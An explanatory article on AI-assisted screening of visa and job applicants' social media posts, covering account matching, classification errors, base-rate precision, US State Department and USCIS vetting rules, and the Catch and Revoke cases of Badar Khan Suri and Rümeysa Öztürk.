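# AI screening of job and visa applicants' online speech: practice, accuracy, law and self-censorship

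## How online speech is collected, scored and used in decisions

Online speech screening means searching and judging what a person has posted, liked or shared online in order to make a decision about them. Governments screen applicants for visas, residence permits and citizenship, and employers screen job applicants. Some screeners scroll through a profile themselves, while others buy software that finds the applicant's accounts, sorts the posts into categories such as threat or hate speech, and compiles a report for an officer or recruiter.

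The largest known number of affected applicants is in the United States, where visa applicants must list the social media usernames or handles they have used in the past five years. The Brennan Center, a legal research group that has challenged the rule in court, reports in *The Government’s Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025) that it affects about 14 million temporary-visa applicants a year. Applicants in a growing number of visa categories, including foreign journalists since October 2026, must also set their profiles to public so that consular officers can carry out what the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) calls an "online presence review".

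Nobody has a comparable count for employers. Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates’ Social Media Profiles* (2018) reported a poll of more than 1,000 hiring managers and personnel staff. Of these, 70% looked candidates up on social networks, and 57% of those who did had found something that led them not to hire a candidate. The 70% figure is old but still quoted. Ferretly's *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* (2026), from a company that sells such checks, notes that no major employer study of the subject has collected data since 2020.

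Screeners give fairly similar reasons for checking online speech. The State Department calls every visa decision "fundamentally a national security decision". US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and naturalization, replied to critics in its *30-Day Public Comment Response Matrix* (2025). It argued that posts can confirm or contradict what an applicant has written about work and travel, expose fraud, and sometimes reveal a threat, because criminals and terrorists have disclosed their intentions online. In a survey reported in Maurer's *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches* (2016), employers who had rejected candidates over online findings cited illegal activity and discrepancies with the application. Some targets are much vaguer. The Brennan Center quotes a 2025 instruction to consular officers to look for "hostility" towards American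 culture, government or founding principles, and for a "history of political activism".

### Finding the accounts and the posts

Ana Souza, an invented applicant, is a 27-year-old civil engineer from Brazil. An American firm wants to hire her and orders a social media check. She will need a work visa, so a consular officer will look at her accounts too.

The first step is account matching, or deciding which online accounts belong to the applicant. The consulate has a list of accounts that she supplied. USCIS, which has proposed collecting such lists from its own applicants, argues that they save time and "prevent mis-associations". The employer's contractor may start with little more than a name, a photograph and a city. Ferretly advertises software that compares image, name, username and location against a database of a billion profiles, and it offers optional confirmation of the matches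 by human analysts.

The typical error at this step is attributing a namesake's posts to the applicant. Brazil has many Ana Souzas, and one of them may post about guns. Airlines had the same problem with security lists. *Probability and the War on Terror* opens with a mother at Minneapolis airport in 2004 who learned that her baby, John Anderson, shared a suspected terrorist's name. More information about the person helps, and language models now extract a lot of it from ordinary writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. When tuned so that 99% of its proposed links were correct, the system found 45.1% of the true pairs, compared with 0.1% for adapted older methods. On a harder task, linking Reddit users across film forums, it found 2.8%. Such software can therefore link Ana to a pseudonym she never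 meant to connect with her name, or miss the account, depending on how much she reveals.

Visa officers may draw on social media, search results and press coverage, according to *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*, a University of Washington guide for its foreign students. USCIS has committed to reading only public content and never asking for passwords. Nextgov's *DHS is Using Fake Social Media Profiles to Investigate Immigrants* (2019) reported that USCIS officers may view this content using invented identities and may record "reasonably relevant" information about people connected with the applicant. They may not message, befriend or follow anyone. The commercial service Ferretly analyses likes, replies and reposts as well as original posts.

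A like is a weak sign of what someone thinks, since a person might like a crude joke just because a relative posted it. Seitz, in the Daily Dot, described a video of what appeared to be a report by the screening company Fama, in which the software had rated tweets "Bad" for containing swear words, even though the account holder had only liked them.

### Sorting and scoring

Software sorts the collected posts in three ways, and many products combine them. The simplest is a keyword list, where the program flags any post that contains a listed word. A trained classifier adjusts its internal weights until its output agrees with the labels that people have given to thousands of posts ("threat", "hate speech" or "harmless"). It then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags every post that scores above a cut-off the operator chooses. Lowering the cut-off catches more real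 threats but also flags more harmless posts. A language model follows a written instruction ("does this post endorse violence?") and produces a label, often with a reason.

Suppose Ana posted a photo of a slogan calling for the death of policemen, with a caption saying it made her sick. A keyword list flags the slogan. A classifier may also flag it if its training data had few examples of people quoting slogans to condemn them. A language model is most likely to interpret the post correctly, provided the collection step stored her caption with the photo. If only the photo was stored, no later step can correct the error.

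Translation adds further errors. A Brazilian student skipping class says "Hoje vou matar aula", which literally means "today I am going to kill class". Commenters on the USCIS plan warned about mistranslation, slang and sarcasm. USCIS replied that its staff have long experience with foreign-language documents and training in cultural nuance, and that applicants can respond with a certified translation. Applicants can do so only if they learn which post caused the problem.

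The results then go into a report or a risk score. Ferretly's web page *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* shows a sample tally of two disparaging posts, six with profanity, four on "Politics/Government" and one threat. The report includes the supporting posts, but a hurried recruiter sees the tally first, and it counts Ana's disgust at the slogan the same as a stranger's enthusiasm for it. A single score gives even less detail and is harder to contest. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* tested two AI recruitment platforms in 2026 and found that identical CVs received different scores on different attempts, with little explanation of how the software had reached them. Those platforms scored CVs rather than posts, but scores for posts could have the same problem.

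### Decision and storage

In principle, a person now makes the decision, and agencies insist on this. Their claim depends on the difference between software that decides, for example by refusing anyone who scores above a threshold, and software that points a person to material and leaves the judgement to them. In November 2025 USCIS stated that its determinations are made by trained officers, "not by computer systems or algorithms", and that it used no artificial intelligence for social media vetting. About two weeks later, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it announced a vetting centre that would use AI among other technology, though that announcement covered the review of applications generally. Vendors also describe their products as supplying leads, and Ferretly says that "a flag is a starting point for review".

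How reassuring the distinction is depends on what the person does with the lead. The US government's budget office calls an AI use "high impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, a definition quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). A tool can therefore qualify without being the only basis for a decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classes one of its border tools as high impact even though the tool's inventory entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, says it gives analysts "possible matches to manually review" and is never the sole basis for action. But FedScoop, which covers government technology, found that DHS makes heavy use of a process for exempting tools from that label. DHS exempted a different border tool because an agent reviews its output. Just Security,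 a law and policy site, disputes this reasoning, arguing that the tool's purpose is to set off the events that end in detention.

The objection also applies to posts. The officer reads Ana's file because the software picked it out, and reads the flagged post first, perhaps in a bad translation. The typical human error is to treat the flag as evidence rather than as a reason to look. The main safeguard is a chance to reply. USCIS promises that it will generally not refuse a benefit over social media content without first showing applicants the material and hearing their reply. The promise excludes "discretionary overseas denials". It does little for Ana, because a State Department consulate decides her visa.

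According to the Brennan Center, DHS keeps a file on every non-citizen that can include social media handles and search results, and it holds these files for 100 years, even after the person becomes a citizen. Commenters asked for deletion once a case closes, but DHS replied in its *60-Day Public Comment Response Matrix* that it will treat identifiers like other application data. Commercial screeners keep files only on people a client has asked them to check, and those people can request a copy, according to *Ferretly*, a listing by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Storage adds its own kind of error, because a correction may not reach every copy. Ana may persuade one officer that the gun enthusiast is somebody else, but years later a second officer may find the old flag without the explanation.

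### How many flags are right

A false positive is a harmless post or person that the screening flags. A false negative is a post or person that it should have flagged but didn't. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, such as the 99% in the account-matching experiment. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everyone screened, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

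In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, a government screens 1,000,000 applicants, of whom 100 are real threats. Its software catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Real threats | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 are threats, so precision is about 0.9%. The software has still classified 99% of all applicants correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate. Even if the software caught all 100 threats, precision would still be under 1%. For half the flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 11,000, instead of one in 100.

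Precision is low because threats are rare. On a test set in which half the people are threats, the same software has a precision of about 99%, which is one reason to ask what mixture of cases a vendor used for testing. Wainer and Savage worked through a similar example, an imaginary telephone detector that is 99% accurate and listens to 300 million people, 3,000 of whom are terrorists. It would flag 2,970 terrorists and 2,999,970 innocent people.

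Defenders of screening can fairly reply that the software narrows the search. Before it ran, one applicant in 10,000 was a threat; among those flagged, it is one in 112, and officers have 10,089 files to read instead of a million. If the officers catch 90% of the remaining threats and wrongly suspect 1% of the harmless applicants, and if their mistakes are independent of the software's, their review leaves 81 threats and about 100 harmless people, which raises precision from 0.9% to roughly 45%. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because an officer who relies on the same mistranslation or the same namesake's account will tend to repeat the software's error. False positives can also harm applicants whom officers later clear. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, which advises employers, asserts in *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* that consulates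 use AI to flag posts and that the extra review can delay visas for months.

### Targets with no right answer

This arithmetic assumes that someone could, at least in principle, identify the 100 threats. An attack or a conviction would settle some cases. But Duke Law's *US State Dept. Review of Social Media for Foreign Student Visa Applicants* records that consular officers look for "hostile attitudes" among student applicants. Ana has shared an article calling an American war a crime. One officer counts that as hostility towards the government, and another counts it as an opinion that many Americans hold. No later event will show which officer was right, so nobody can fill in the table or calculate a false-positive rate or precision.

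Technology experts made this argument in 2017 about a plan to use computers to predict who would become a "positively contributing member of society". According to the Brennan Center, they wrote that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of such traits. A developer can measure how often the software agrees with the officers who labelled its training posts, but high agreement shows only that it has learned those officers' opinions. The agency could instead measure how well the software detects something narrower, such as "calls for violence against Americans", but it would then no longer be screening for hostility. Commenters asked USCIS to publish standards for which speech can count against an applicant, and it responded by citing its privacy rules and its officers' training.

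Applicants who cannot tell which posts will count have a reason to post less. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech because they fear consequences. It can happen even if no application is refused, for example when an applicant, before applying, deletes an article they had shared or stops sharing such articles.

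## US visa and green card applicants: disclosure and review of social media accounts

US visa forms have included a question about social media identifiers, meaning usernames or handles, since 2019. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve the questions on federal forms, allowed the State Department to add it that year. Morrow (2026), in *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements*, writes that in 2021 OMB rejected a plan by DHS, which includes USCIS and the border agency, to collect the same information, because the department had not proved that it would be useful. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that is suing for OMB's records, reports in its summary *FOIA Lawsuit* that OMB turned DHS down twice under President Biden. Under President Trump, OMB approved a request covering several of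 the same forms without explaining why.

A list of handles only tells officers where an applicant's posts are. In 2025 the State Department began ordering them to read the posts.

### The 2025 cables and the visas they cover

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order to keep out foreigners who "bear hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. The State Department sent embassies and consulates instructions for carrying out the order in official messages called cables. The fullest account of these cables is UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which the car workers' union and two other unions, all with members in universities, filed against the government. It presents one side's case, and the unions' description of the whole effort as surveillance of disfavoured opinions is an allegation. The cables it quotes are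 better established, since the May cable is also an exhibit in a lawsuit by Harvard, and a senior adviser in the State Department's consular bureau testified that the March cable was guidance for carrying out the president's orders.

The cable of 25 March 2025 made a social media check mandatory for three groups of student and exchange-visitor applicants:

- people whom the officer had reason to believe had openly advocated for a designated terrorist organisation
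- people who had held a student or exchange visa status in the United States between 7 October 2023 and 31 August 2024
- people whose record in the government's student-tracking database had been terminated since 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, students protested over Gaza on US campuses during the 2023–24 academic year. Anyone who had studied in the United States that year and needed a new visa had to undergo a social media check, even if they had not protested. Consular officers referred these cases to their Fraud Prevention Unit.

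On 27 May the department paused student visa appointments while it prepared a wider programme. Three days later it began a pilot of online presence reviews for people travelling to Harvard on temporary visas, including guest speakers and contractors, citing violence and antisemitism at the university. On 18 June it extended the reviews to all student and exchange applicants, and it has since added other groups.

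| Date | Applicants covered |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | The three student and exchange groups above |
| 30 May 2025 | Temporary-visa applicants travelling to Harvard |
| 18 June 2025 | All students and exchange visitors (F, M, J) |
| December 2025 | Skilled workers (H-1B) and their dependants (H-4) |
| 30 March 2026 | Domestic workers of diplomats and officials (A-3, G-5, some C-3); trainees (H-3) and dependants; fiancé(e)s and some spouses of US citizens, with their children (K); cultural exchange (Q); religious workers (R); witnesses, informants and victims of crime (S, T, U) |
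| 1 October 2026 | Foreign journalists (I); Canadian and Mexican professionals (TN) and dependants (TD) |

Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reported that the H-1B checks at first focused on people who had worked in fields such as fact-checking and content moderation. The extension to journalists leaked before the State Department announced it. The department declined to confirm an internal memo when Lewis asked about it in August for *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026), then officially announced the extension six weeks later.

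Applicants for ordinary tourist and business visas (B-1 and B-2) must also disclose their handles, but the announcements do not make a review of their accounts mandatory. An officer may review them anyway, since the State Department says it applies its vetting standard "consistently across all visa applicants". Ana Souza, the invented engineer, would probably apply for an H-1B, for which review has been compulsory since December 2025.

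### What officers look for, and where

The June cable told officers to look for the hostile attitudes described in the executive order and for support for terrorists or other, unspecified threats to national security. It also named political activism. Officers were to consider refusing an activist even if the activity "might not lead to an INA 212(a) ineligibility", a ground for exclusion under section 212(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act. To justify this, the cable quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had said that the department did not want "to import activists who will disrupt and undermine scholarly activity".

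Rubio says he is worried about disruption, but officers have to judge that risk from posts about other things. If Ana had helped organise a march against higher bus fares in São Paulo, her posts would show activism and perhaps a talent for organising, but they would be weak evidence of whether she would disrupt an American workplace. Officials also seem to have had little written guidance on antisemitism. John Armstrong, the senior official in the consular bureau, testified in July 2025 that he could not remember "a concrete piece of guidance", given to him or to visa office staff, on what the word covers.

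The search extends beyond the accounts an applicant has listed. The June cable directed officers to review the applicant's "entire online presence", using search engines, other online resources and any database open to the consular section. An old blog comment, a signature on an open letter or a newspaper photograph of Ana at the march could come up. Leaving an account off the form therefore offers little protection, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) warns applicants that errors and gaps may lead to delays, denials or further investigation.

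### Private and missing profiles

Applicants in the table's categories must open their profiles, a rule with no equivalent in the older disclosure requirement. The May 2025 cable on Harvard told officers to consider whether a private account, or no online presence at all, "may be reflective of evasiveness" and cast doubt on the applicant's credibility. Officers were to ask for the accounts to be opened and to remind applicants that limited visibility could look like an attempt to hide something.

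Those words come from the Harvard pilot. In its public announcement of September 2026, the department repeats the instruction to open accounts but states no penalty for keeping them closed, so applicants cannot tell from it how much a locked profile will count. The US embassy in New Delhi had gone further in July 2025, telling a newspaper that students should keep their accounts public throughout their stay.

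The rule has a plausible rationale, since someone with damaging posts has a reason to hide them, but a private account is weak evidence of a threat because many harmless people have one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of real threats and 40% of everyone else keep their accounts private. If one applicant in 10,000 is a threat, a private account raises the odds only to about one in 6,700. An officer who treats a private account as a sign of evasiveness would be wrong nearly every time. An applicant who has never used social media is in a worse position, because she has no account to make public.

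When applicants make their accounts public for the consulate, other people can see them too. A woman applying for a U visa, which is for victims of certain crimes who help the police, has to make her profile visible to the man she reported.

USCIS, by contrast, doesn't ask applicants to change their privacy settings and reads only public posts. In its November 2025 replies to public comments, it said that answers to its social media question, "or lack thereof", would help to guide an inquiry. A blank answer could therefore attract attention, although USCIS doesn't call it evasive.

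### Green cards and other USCIS applications

USCIS, which mostly handles applications from people already in the country, developed its content rules alongside the cables. On 9 April 2025 it announced that antisemitic activity on social media would count against green card applicants, foreign students and anyone affiliated with an educational institution "linked to antisemitic activity". Its main example was support for Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Hezbollah or the Houthis. On 19 August it added "anti-American" views to the factors in its written policy for discretionary decisions, although an April press release had already mentioned vetting for them.

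Even when a person applying for a green card from inside the United States meets every formal requirement, the officer weighs the favourable and unfavourable facts and has discretion to refuse. In March 2026 USCIS issued further guidance on how to weigh them. The complaint, citing a *New York Times* report about the agency's training materials, alleges that officers were told to treat a history of supporting anti-American views or antisemitic terrorism, ideologies or groups as "overwhelmingly negative". Steady work and family ties would rarely outweigh a factor described that way.

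The materials included two example posts. One was a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine". The other read "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". A defender of the guidance could say that the map denies Israel's right to exist, which many people regard as antisemitic. The slogan is harder to defend as an example, because it accuses a government of violence and could come from someone who also opposes Hamas. Neither post mentions the United States or endorses a terrorist group. The definition of antisemitism that Trump's January 2025 order adopted lists the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is racist as an example. The definition's lead drafter has repeatedly objected to officials using it to punish political speech.

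USCIS answers that DHS policy forbids staff to collect or use information about speech that the First Amendment protects. One exception covers information relevant to administrative activity under a law that DHS enforces. Deciding a green card application seems to fit that exception, so the policy may do little to limit the review of applicants' speech. The Privacy Act, which USCIS also cites, limits the records that agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents use their free-speech rights, but that limit doesn't cover people still waiting for a green card.

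### Five years of handles, and how many people USCIS checks

In March 2025 USCIS proposed asking its own applicants for their social media identifiers. USCIS's *Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s) on Immigration Forms* shows the new question, which asks whether the person has had or used a social media account in the past five years. It would go on nine forms, including the main green card application. OMB approved the plan on 11 February 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS proposes to collect social media identifiers on certain forms*. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026) notes that the approval lasts one year unless OMB renews it.

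In its notice, USCIS estimated 3,468,668 respondents a year, a figure that the Brennan Center (2025) cited in comments opposing the plan. Some of them are US citizens, who may also have to supply handles when they sponsor a spouse or relative. USCIS acknowledged this and argued that it often has to verify the citizen's relationship to the applicant. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to fill in the forms by an average of one hour each, or about 3.5 million hours a year across all respondents. However, it expects the question to make little difference to most people, who rarely have several accounts on one platform or change usernames.

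Far fewer people have been checked. USCIS said that it had screened the social media activity of 3,568 people between 20 January and 29 April 2025. For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it reported 12,502 individual checks for anti-American views. At an annual rate, both figures equal roughly one check for every 270 applicants, based on an intake of 3.47 million a year. This is approximate because the 3.47 million is a forecast for nine forms, not a count of everyone who applied in 2025. But even if all the remaining checks in that fiscal year took place after April, officers averaged at most about 58 a day, compared with a forecast intake of about 9,500 applications a day.

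This fits the procedure USCIS described in its replies. Officers check an applicant's accounts when an initial screening "indicates possible information of concern" or when they need to confirm something. The agency refused to set criteria for who gets a check, or to require reasonable suspicion, because it wants vetting to be "as broad as possible". The published figures predate the collection of handles, which would make a much larger programme easier to run. Neither figure shows how many checks turned up anything or led to a refusal. The State Department's September 2026 announcement gives no figures for its own reviews.

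### Travellers who do not need a visa

Citizens of 42 countries can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa if they obtain an online permit called ESTA. The Brennan Center (2026) estimates that roughly 14.5 million people apply for ESTA each year, about as many as apply for visas. The ESTA form already has an optional social media question. On 10 December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave notice that it would make the question mandatory and have it cover five years. It also wanted five years of phone numbers, ten years of email addresses, details of family members and biometric data including DNA, all "when feasible".

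The proposal had not taken effect by early December 2026. An agency that wants to change a form normally publishes a notice with 60 days for comment, then a second notice with 30 days, after which OMB decides whether to approve the change. Comments on the first notice closed on 9 February. In *Policy primer ESTA social media screening* (2026), the American Institute of Physics expected the second notice in March or April. Van der Velde searched the Federal Register and OMB's records on 3 December and found no sign of the second notice (*The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, 2026).

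CBP may also be narrowing the plan. CBP official Matt Davies said at a travel industry conference in May that the agency was reviewing 2,000 comments and considering "a waterfall approach", in which the amount of social media information required would depend on a traveller's other answers. He thought any change was unlikely before late 2026, according to Travel Weekly's *U.S. considers revised approach to social media screening of foreign travelers* (2026).

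CBP previously proposed making the question mandatory in November 2021, though applicants could still have answered "none". OMB's review lasted 15 months after the second notice, and CBP removed the requirement in May 2023. Van der Velde sees this as a reason not to assume the current plan will succeed. The precedent is weaker than it was a year ago, because OMB approved the USCIS collection in February 2026 after rejecting a similar DHS plan in 2021.

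### The legal grounds for refusing someone over a post

The statute's most direct ground for exclusion covers anyone who "endorses or espouses terrorist activity", or who persuades others to do so or to support a terrorist organisation. A related clause treats some communications as material support for terrorism. A post praising a bombing could fall under these provisions, but one calling American foreign policy immoral could not, unless the officer reads an endorsement of violence into it.

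The Act also allows the government to exclude a person whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". The government cannot exclude someone on this ground for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary of State personally determines that admitting the person would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest.

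Activism that triggers neither provision can still count against an applicant under the ordinary rules. Under section 214(b), most people seeking a temporary visa must satisfy the officer that they qualify for the category they want. The State Department adds that they must credibly show a "genuine intent to abide by the terms of admission". An officer who believes that a student is coming to protest could decide that she has failed to show she is coming to study. This is probably how the June cable's instruction on activism works in practice. The applicant has little to contest, because the formal reason for refusal is that she failed to persuade the officer, rather than anything she wrote.

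USCIS usually considers posts when it exercises the discretion described above, but some benefits are not discretionary. Commenters on its plan pointed out that naturalisation is one of these, so anyone who meets the requirements for citizenship is entitled to it. A post could still affect a naturalisation case if it revealed fraud or contradicted the application.

The State Department defends the vetting on the ground that a visa is "a privilege granted at the government's discretion", and says it uses every available source of information to find people who are inadmissible or dangerous. Its spokesperson told Lewis that the vetting should ensure visitors will respect US law and pose no threat to security, public safety or national interests. USCIS argues that people apply voluntarily and that anyone can read a public post without a warrant. It concedes that the new question may influence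 the decisions of "a limited number" of travellers and applicants, but gives priority to security.

These arguments strongly support letting officers look at public accounts, but they are weaker on what officers may conclude from them, because a government with broad power to refuse visas can still refuse one for an unlawful reason. The unions argue that the First Amendment forbids the government to penalise non-citizens in the United States for their opinions, and that dispute is now before the courts. The privilege argument also does not show that reading posts improves decisions. USCIS certified that its collection will have "immediate practical utility", the test that the DHS plan failed in 2021. In support, it explained how posts might expose fraud or threats, but not how often they had done so.

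### Where AI use is documented

The strongest public evidence that the government uses AI to review social media concerns people who already hold visas. In March 2025 *Axios*, citing senior State Department officials, reported AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, as part of a programme for cancelling visas. Federal spending records cited in the complaint also show that the State Department and parts of DHS have bought licences for software that uses AI to search and analyse social media, but they don't show that a consular officer ran Ana's name through it.

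The evidence about applicants is mostly inference. The complaint alleges that DHS's analytical tools also feed into USCIS decisions, but only "upon information and belief", the phrase US plaintiffs use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. USCIS's November 2025 denial may be out of date, because the agency announced a vetting centre soon afterwards.

The unions also argue that officials are "functionally unable" to read the posts of millions of people by hand. If an officer spent ten minutes on each person and worked 1,800 hours a year, checking all 3.47 million USCIS respondents would take about 320 full-time officers. That would be expensive but possible, and USCIS has so far checked only a fraction of one per cent of them. Checking the 55 million people who hold US visas, whom the State Department says it vets continuously, would take more than 5,000 officers. The argument is therefore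 persuasive for visa holders but much weaker for USCIS applicants.

The passages the complaint quotes from the consular cables describe officers using search engines and databases, and do not mention AI. One of those databases could be an AI product, since the June cable allows officers to use any database their section can access.

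## Catch and Revoke: how posts led to cancelled visas

Catch and Revoke is the State Department's name for an effort, begun in early 2025, to cancel visas that people already hold. It shows more clearly than any other case how officials turned speech into immigration decisions, because several associations of university teachers and scholars sued, and officials had to testify at a trial in July 2025. The Knight Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* describes the internal files on five students and scholars that the court released in January 2026. The institute's lawyers represented the associations. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the trial judge, Young (2025), ruled against the government but saw "little dispute over the facts".

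### From a list of names to an arrest

In a cable of 28 February 2025 headed "Catch and Revoke", Rubio told consular officers to "vigilantly monitor" visa holders inside and outside the United States through law enforcement databases. If they caught someone misusing a visa, they were generally to revoke it. Armstrong, the senior consular official, testified that the cable created no new legal power and only called for more vigilant use of an existing one. According to an update in May, revocations between 1 March and 15 April were 150% higher than in the same weeks of 2024.

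The five cases in the court files began at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In early March, HSI leaders told its Office of Intelligence to look into campus protesters. Peter Hatch, who ran the office, said this was the first time since he took the job in 2019 that anyone had asked him to review protest activity. His superiors also told him to go through the names on Canary Mission, a website he had never heard of. It profiles more than 5,000 people whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. To finish quickly, Hatch assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts from units that handled counter-terrorism, counter-intelligence, cybercrime and trade.

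Canary Mission supplied most of the names. Others came from the website of Betar US, another pro-Israel group, and from lists that HSI's leaders passed down, some of which apparently started with Tom Homan, the White House "border czar".

The office's analysts normally write a Report of Analysis, a dossier drawn from public and non-public sources, on everyone they review. Because this list was so long, they wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests, about 100 to 200 in all, or fewer than one in 20 of the names. That share is a poor measure of how accurate Canary Mission's profiles are, since some of the people listed were presumably American citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Young made no finding on whether the profiles were true.

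The office passed some of the reports to Andre Watson, head of HSI's National Security Division, who signed letters referring the cases to the State Department. He testified that he had referred every case he received a report on, according to the Knight Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates* (2025). Armstrong said he had reviewed 15 to 20 memos recommending action against student protesters. The analysts therefore did most of the narrowing down of cases, although Hatch had testified that an analyst only "looks for indicators" and does not judge whether an activity supports terrorism.

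The State Department then had two legal routes. One was to cancel the person's visa under section 221(i) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a consular officer or the Secretary of State revoke a visa at any time and does not protect lawful speech. A student whose visa is cancelled this way can be deported.

The other route was the foreign-policy ground for deportation, section 237(a)(4)(C), which also applies to green card holders. It mirrors the foreign-policy ground for refusing entry, including the protection for lawful speech unless the Secretary personally finds a compelling foreign policy interest. Government records produced in another case show four uses of the deportation ground before 2025, all in the 1990s and none over speech inside the United States.

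Officials used the foreign-policy ground against Badar Khan Suri and cancelled the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk. In both cases the arrest came about a week after the report.

| Step | Khan Suri | Öztürk |
|---|---|---|
| Report of Analysis | 10 March 2025 | 17 March 2025 |
| Referral letter | 14 March | 21 March |
| Decision | 15 March, by Rubio | 21 March, by Armstrong |
| Arrest | 17 March | 25 March |
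| Release from detention | 14 May | May |
| Position in early December 2026 | Immigration judge has ruled that he can be deported | Case settled; back in Turkey |

### Badar Khan Suri

Khan Suri, an Indian citizen, came to Georgetown University in Washington in 2022 as a postdoctoral researcher. His wife, an American of Palestinian descent, often criticised the war in Gaza on social media. Khan Suri did so on "a handful of occasions", according to the appeals court opinion in his case, *Badar Khan Suri v. Donald Trump* (Benjamin, 2026). His posts supported Palestinians and objected to the death toll and to American backing for Israel. HSI identified his father-in-law, Ahmed Yousef, as a senior Hamas figure.

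The HSI analyst found no criminal record but accused Khan Suri of spreading "Hamas propaganda" and encouraging antisemitism online, citing public sources. These were the website of the Middle East Forum, a pro-Israel think tank; an Instagram post by someone who claimed to be affiliated with it; articles Khan Suri had written for the news site Middle East Monitor; and his own Instagram posts. The analyst described his posts much more mildly than the accusation, saying they "appear" to be "Pro-Palestinian content".

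The accusation grew firmer as the case moved up to senior officials. Watson wrote to the State Department that Khan Suri was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism". Armstrong's staff looked for more public information about antisemitic conduct or intimidation of Jewish students and found none. Armstrong told Rubio this and warned that judges would closely scrutinize a case based on an academic's public statements. He still recommended the foreign-policy finding, deferring to HSI, and in the same memo referred to the "intimidation and incitement" attributable to Khan Suri. Rubio made the finding that day, also deferring to HSI and adding no evidence.

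Masked agents arrested Khan Suri outside his home two nights later and told him it was because of his "social media". They moved him through Virginia and Louisiana to a detention centre in Texas, where he stayed until a federal judge ordered his release. The government did not contest the judge's finding that it had detained him in retaliation for protected speech, but argued that the court had no power to hear the case. It lost on appeal by two votes to one in July 2026. In September it asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Trump administration asks US Supreme Court to allow detention of pro-Palestinian scholar*.

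An immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, heard Badar Khan Suri's deportation case separately and ruled against him on 28 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Badar Khan Suri set to be deported over criticism of Gaza war*, the text of the decision is not public, and he has until 28 December to appeal.

### Rümeysa Öztürk

The evidence against Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, near Boston, was an opinion piece that she and others published in the student paper in March 2024. It urged Tufts to disclose its investments and sell those linked to Israel, citing credible accusations of deliberate starvation and "plausible genocide". Almost a year later, Canary Mission posted a profile of her that cited "anti-Israel activism".

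HSI's analysts attached the profile and the article to their report, along with a news story about Tufts suspending Students for Justice in Palestine over signs that showed weapons and called for "intifada". The analysts could not find pictures of the signs, and the story attributed nothing to Öztürk. Her link to that group was that she and her co-authors had written that their own group, Graduate Students for Palestine, joined it in rejecting the university's position on divestment. Watson presented this to the State Department as an association that might indicate support for a terrorist organisation.

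Stuart Wilson, a senior visa official, reviewed the referral and wrote that HSI had not provided "any evidence" that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism, or that she had taken part in whatever led to the suspension. The information did not make her ineligible for a visa. Wilson nevertheless told Armstrong that he could cancel her visa at his discretion, "based on the totality of the circumstances", and recommended a "silent" revocation, meaning that nobody would tell her.

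Armstrong agreed the same day. He had written "actions, not words" in his notes, and he testified that the actions were protesting Tufts' relationship with Israel and associating with certain groups. Young believed these were Armstrong's real reasons but thought he had misunderstood the First Amendment, which protects protest and association as well as words.

Plain-clothes agents, most of whom then put on masks, arrested Öztürk on a street in Somerville, and a security camera recorded it. The next day they flew her to a detention centre in Louisiana. On 29 January 2026 an immigration judge ended the deportation case because the government had not proved that she was deportable, according to her lawyers' letter to the appeals court (ACLU, *Fed. R. App. P. 28(j) Letter*, 2026). The government appealed, and in April it fired the judge, who was near the end of a two-year probationary period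 (GBH News, *Immigration judges who ruled in Ozturk, Mahdawi cases fired*, 2026). A week later the two sides settled, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Öztürk, who had completed her doctorate in February, was free to return to Turkey. Her lawyers say the government acknowledged that she had been in the country lawfully throughout her studies. A Homeland Security spokesperson told the Boston University student paper that the department was "glad to see Ozturk self-deported" (*As Rümeysa Öztürk leaves the U.S., questions grow over international student retention*).

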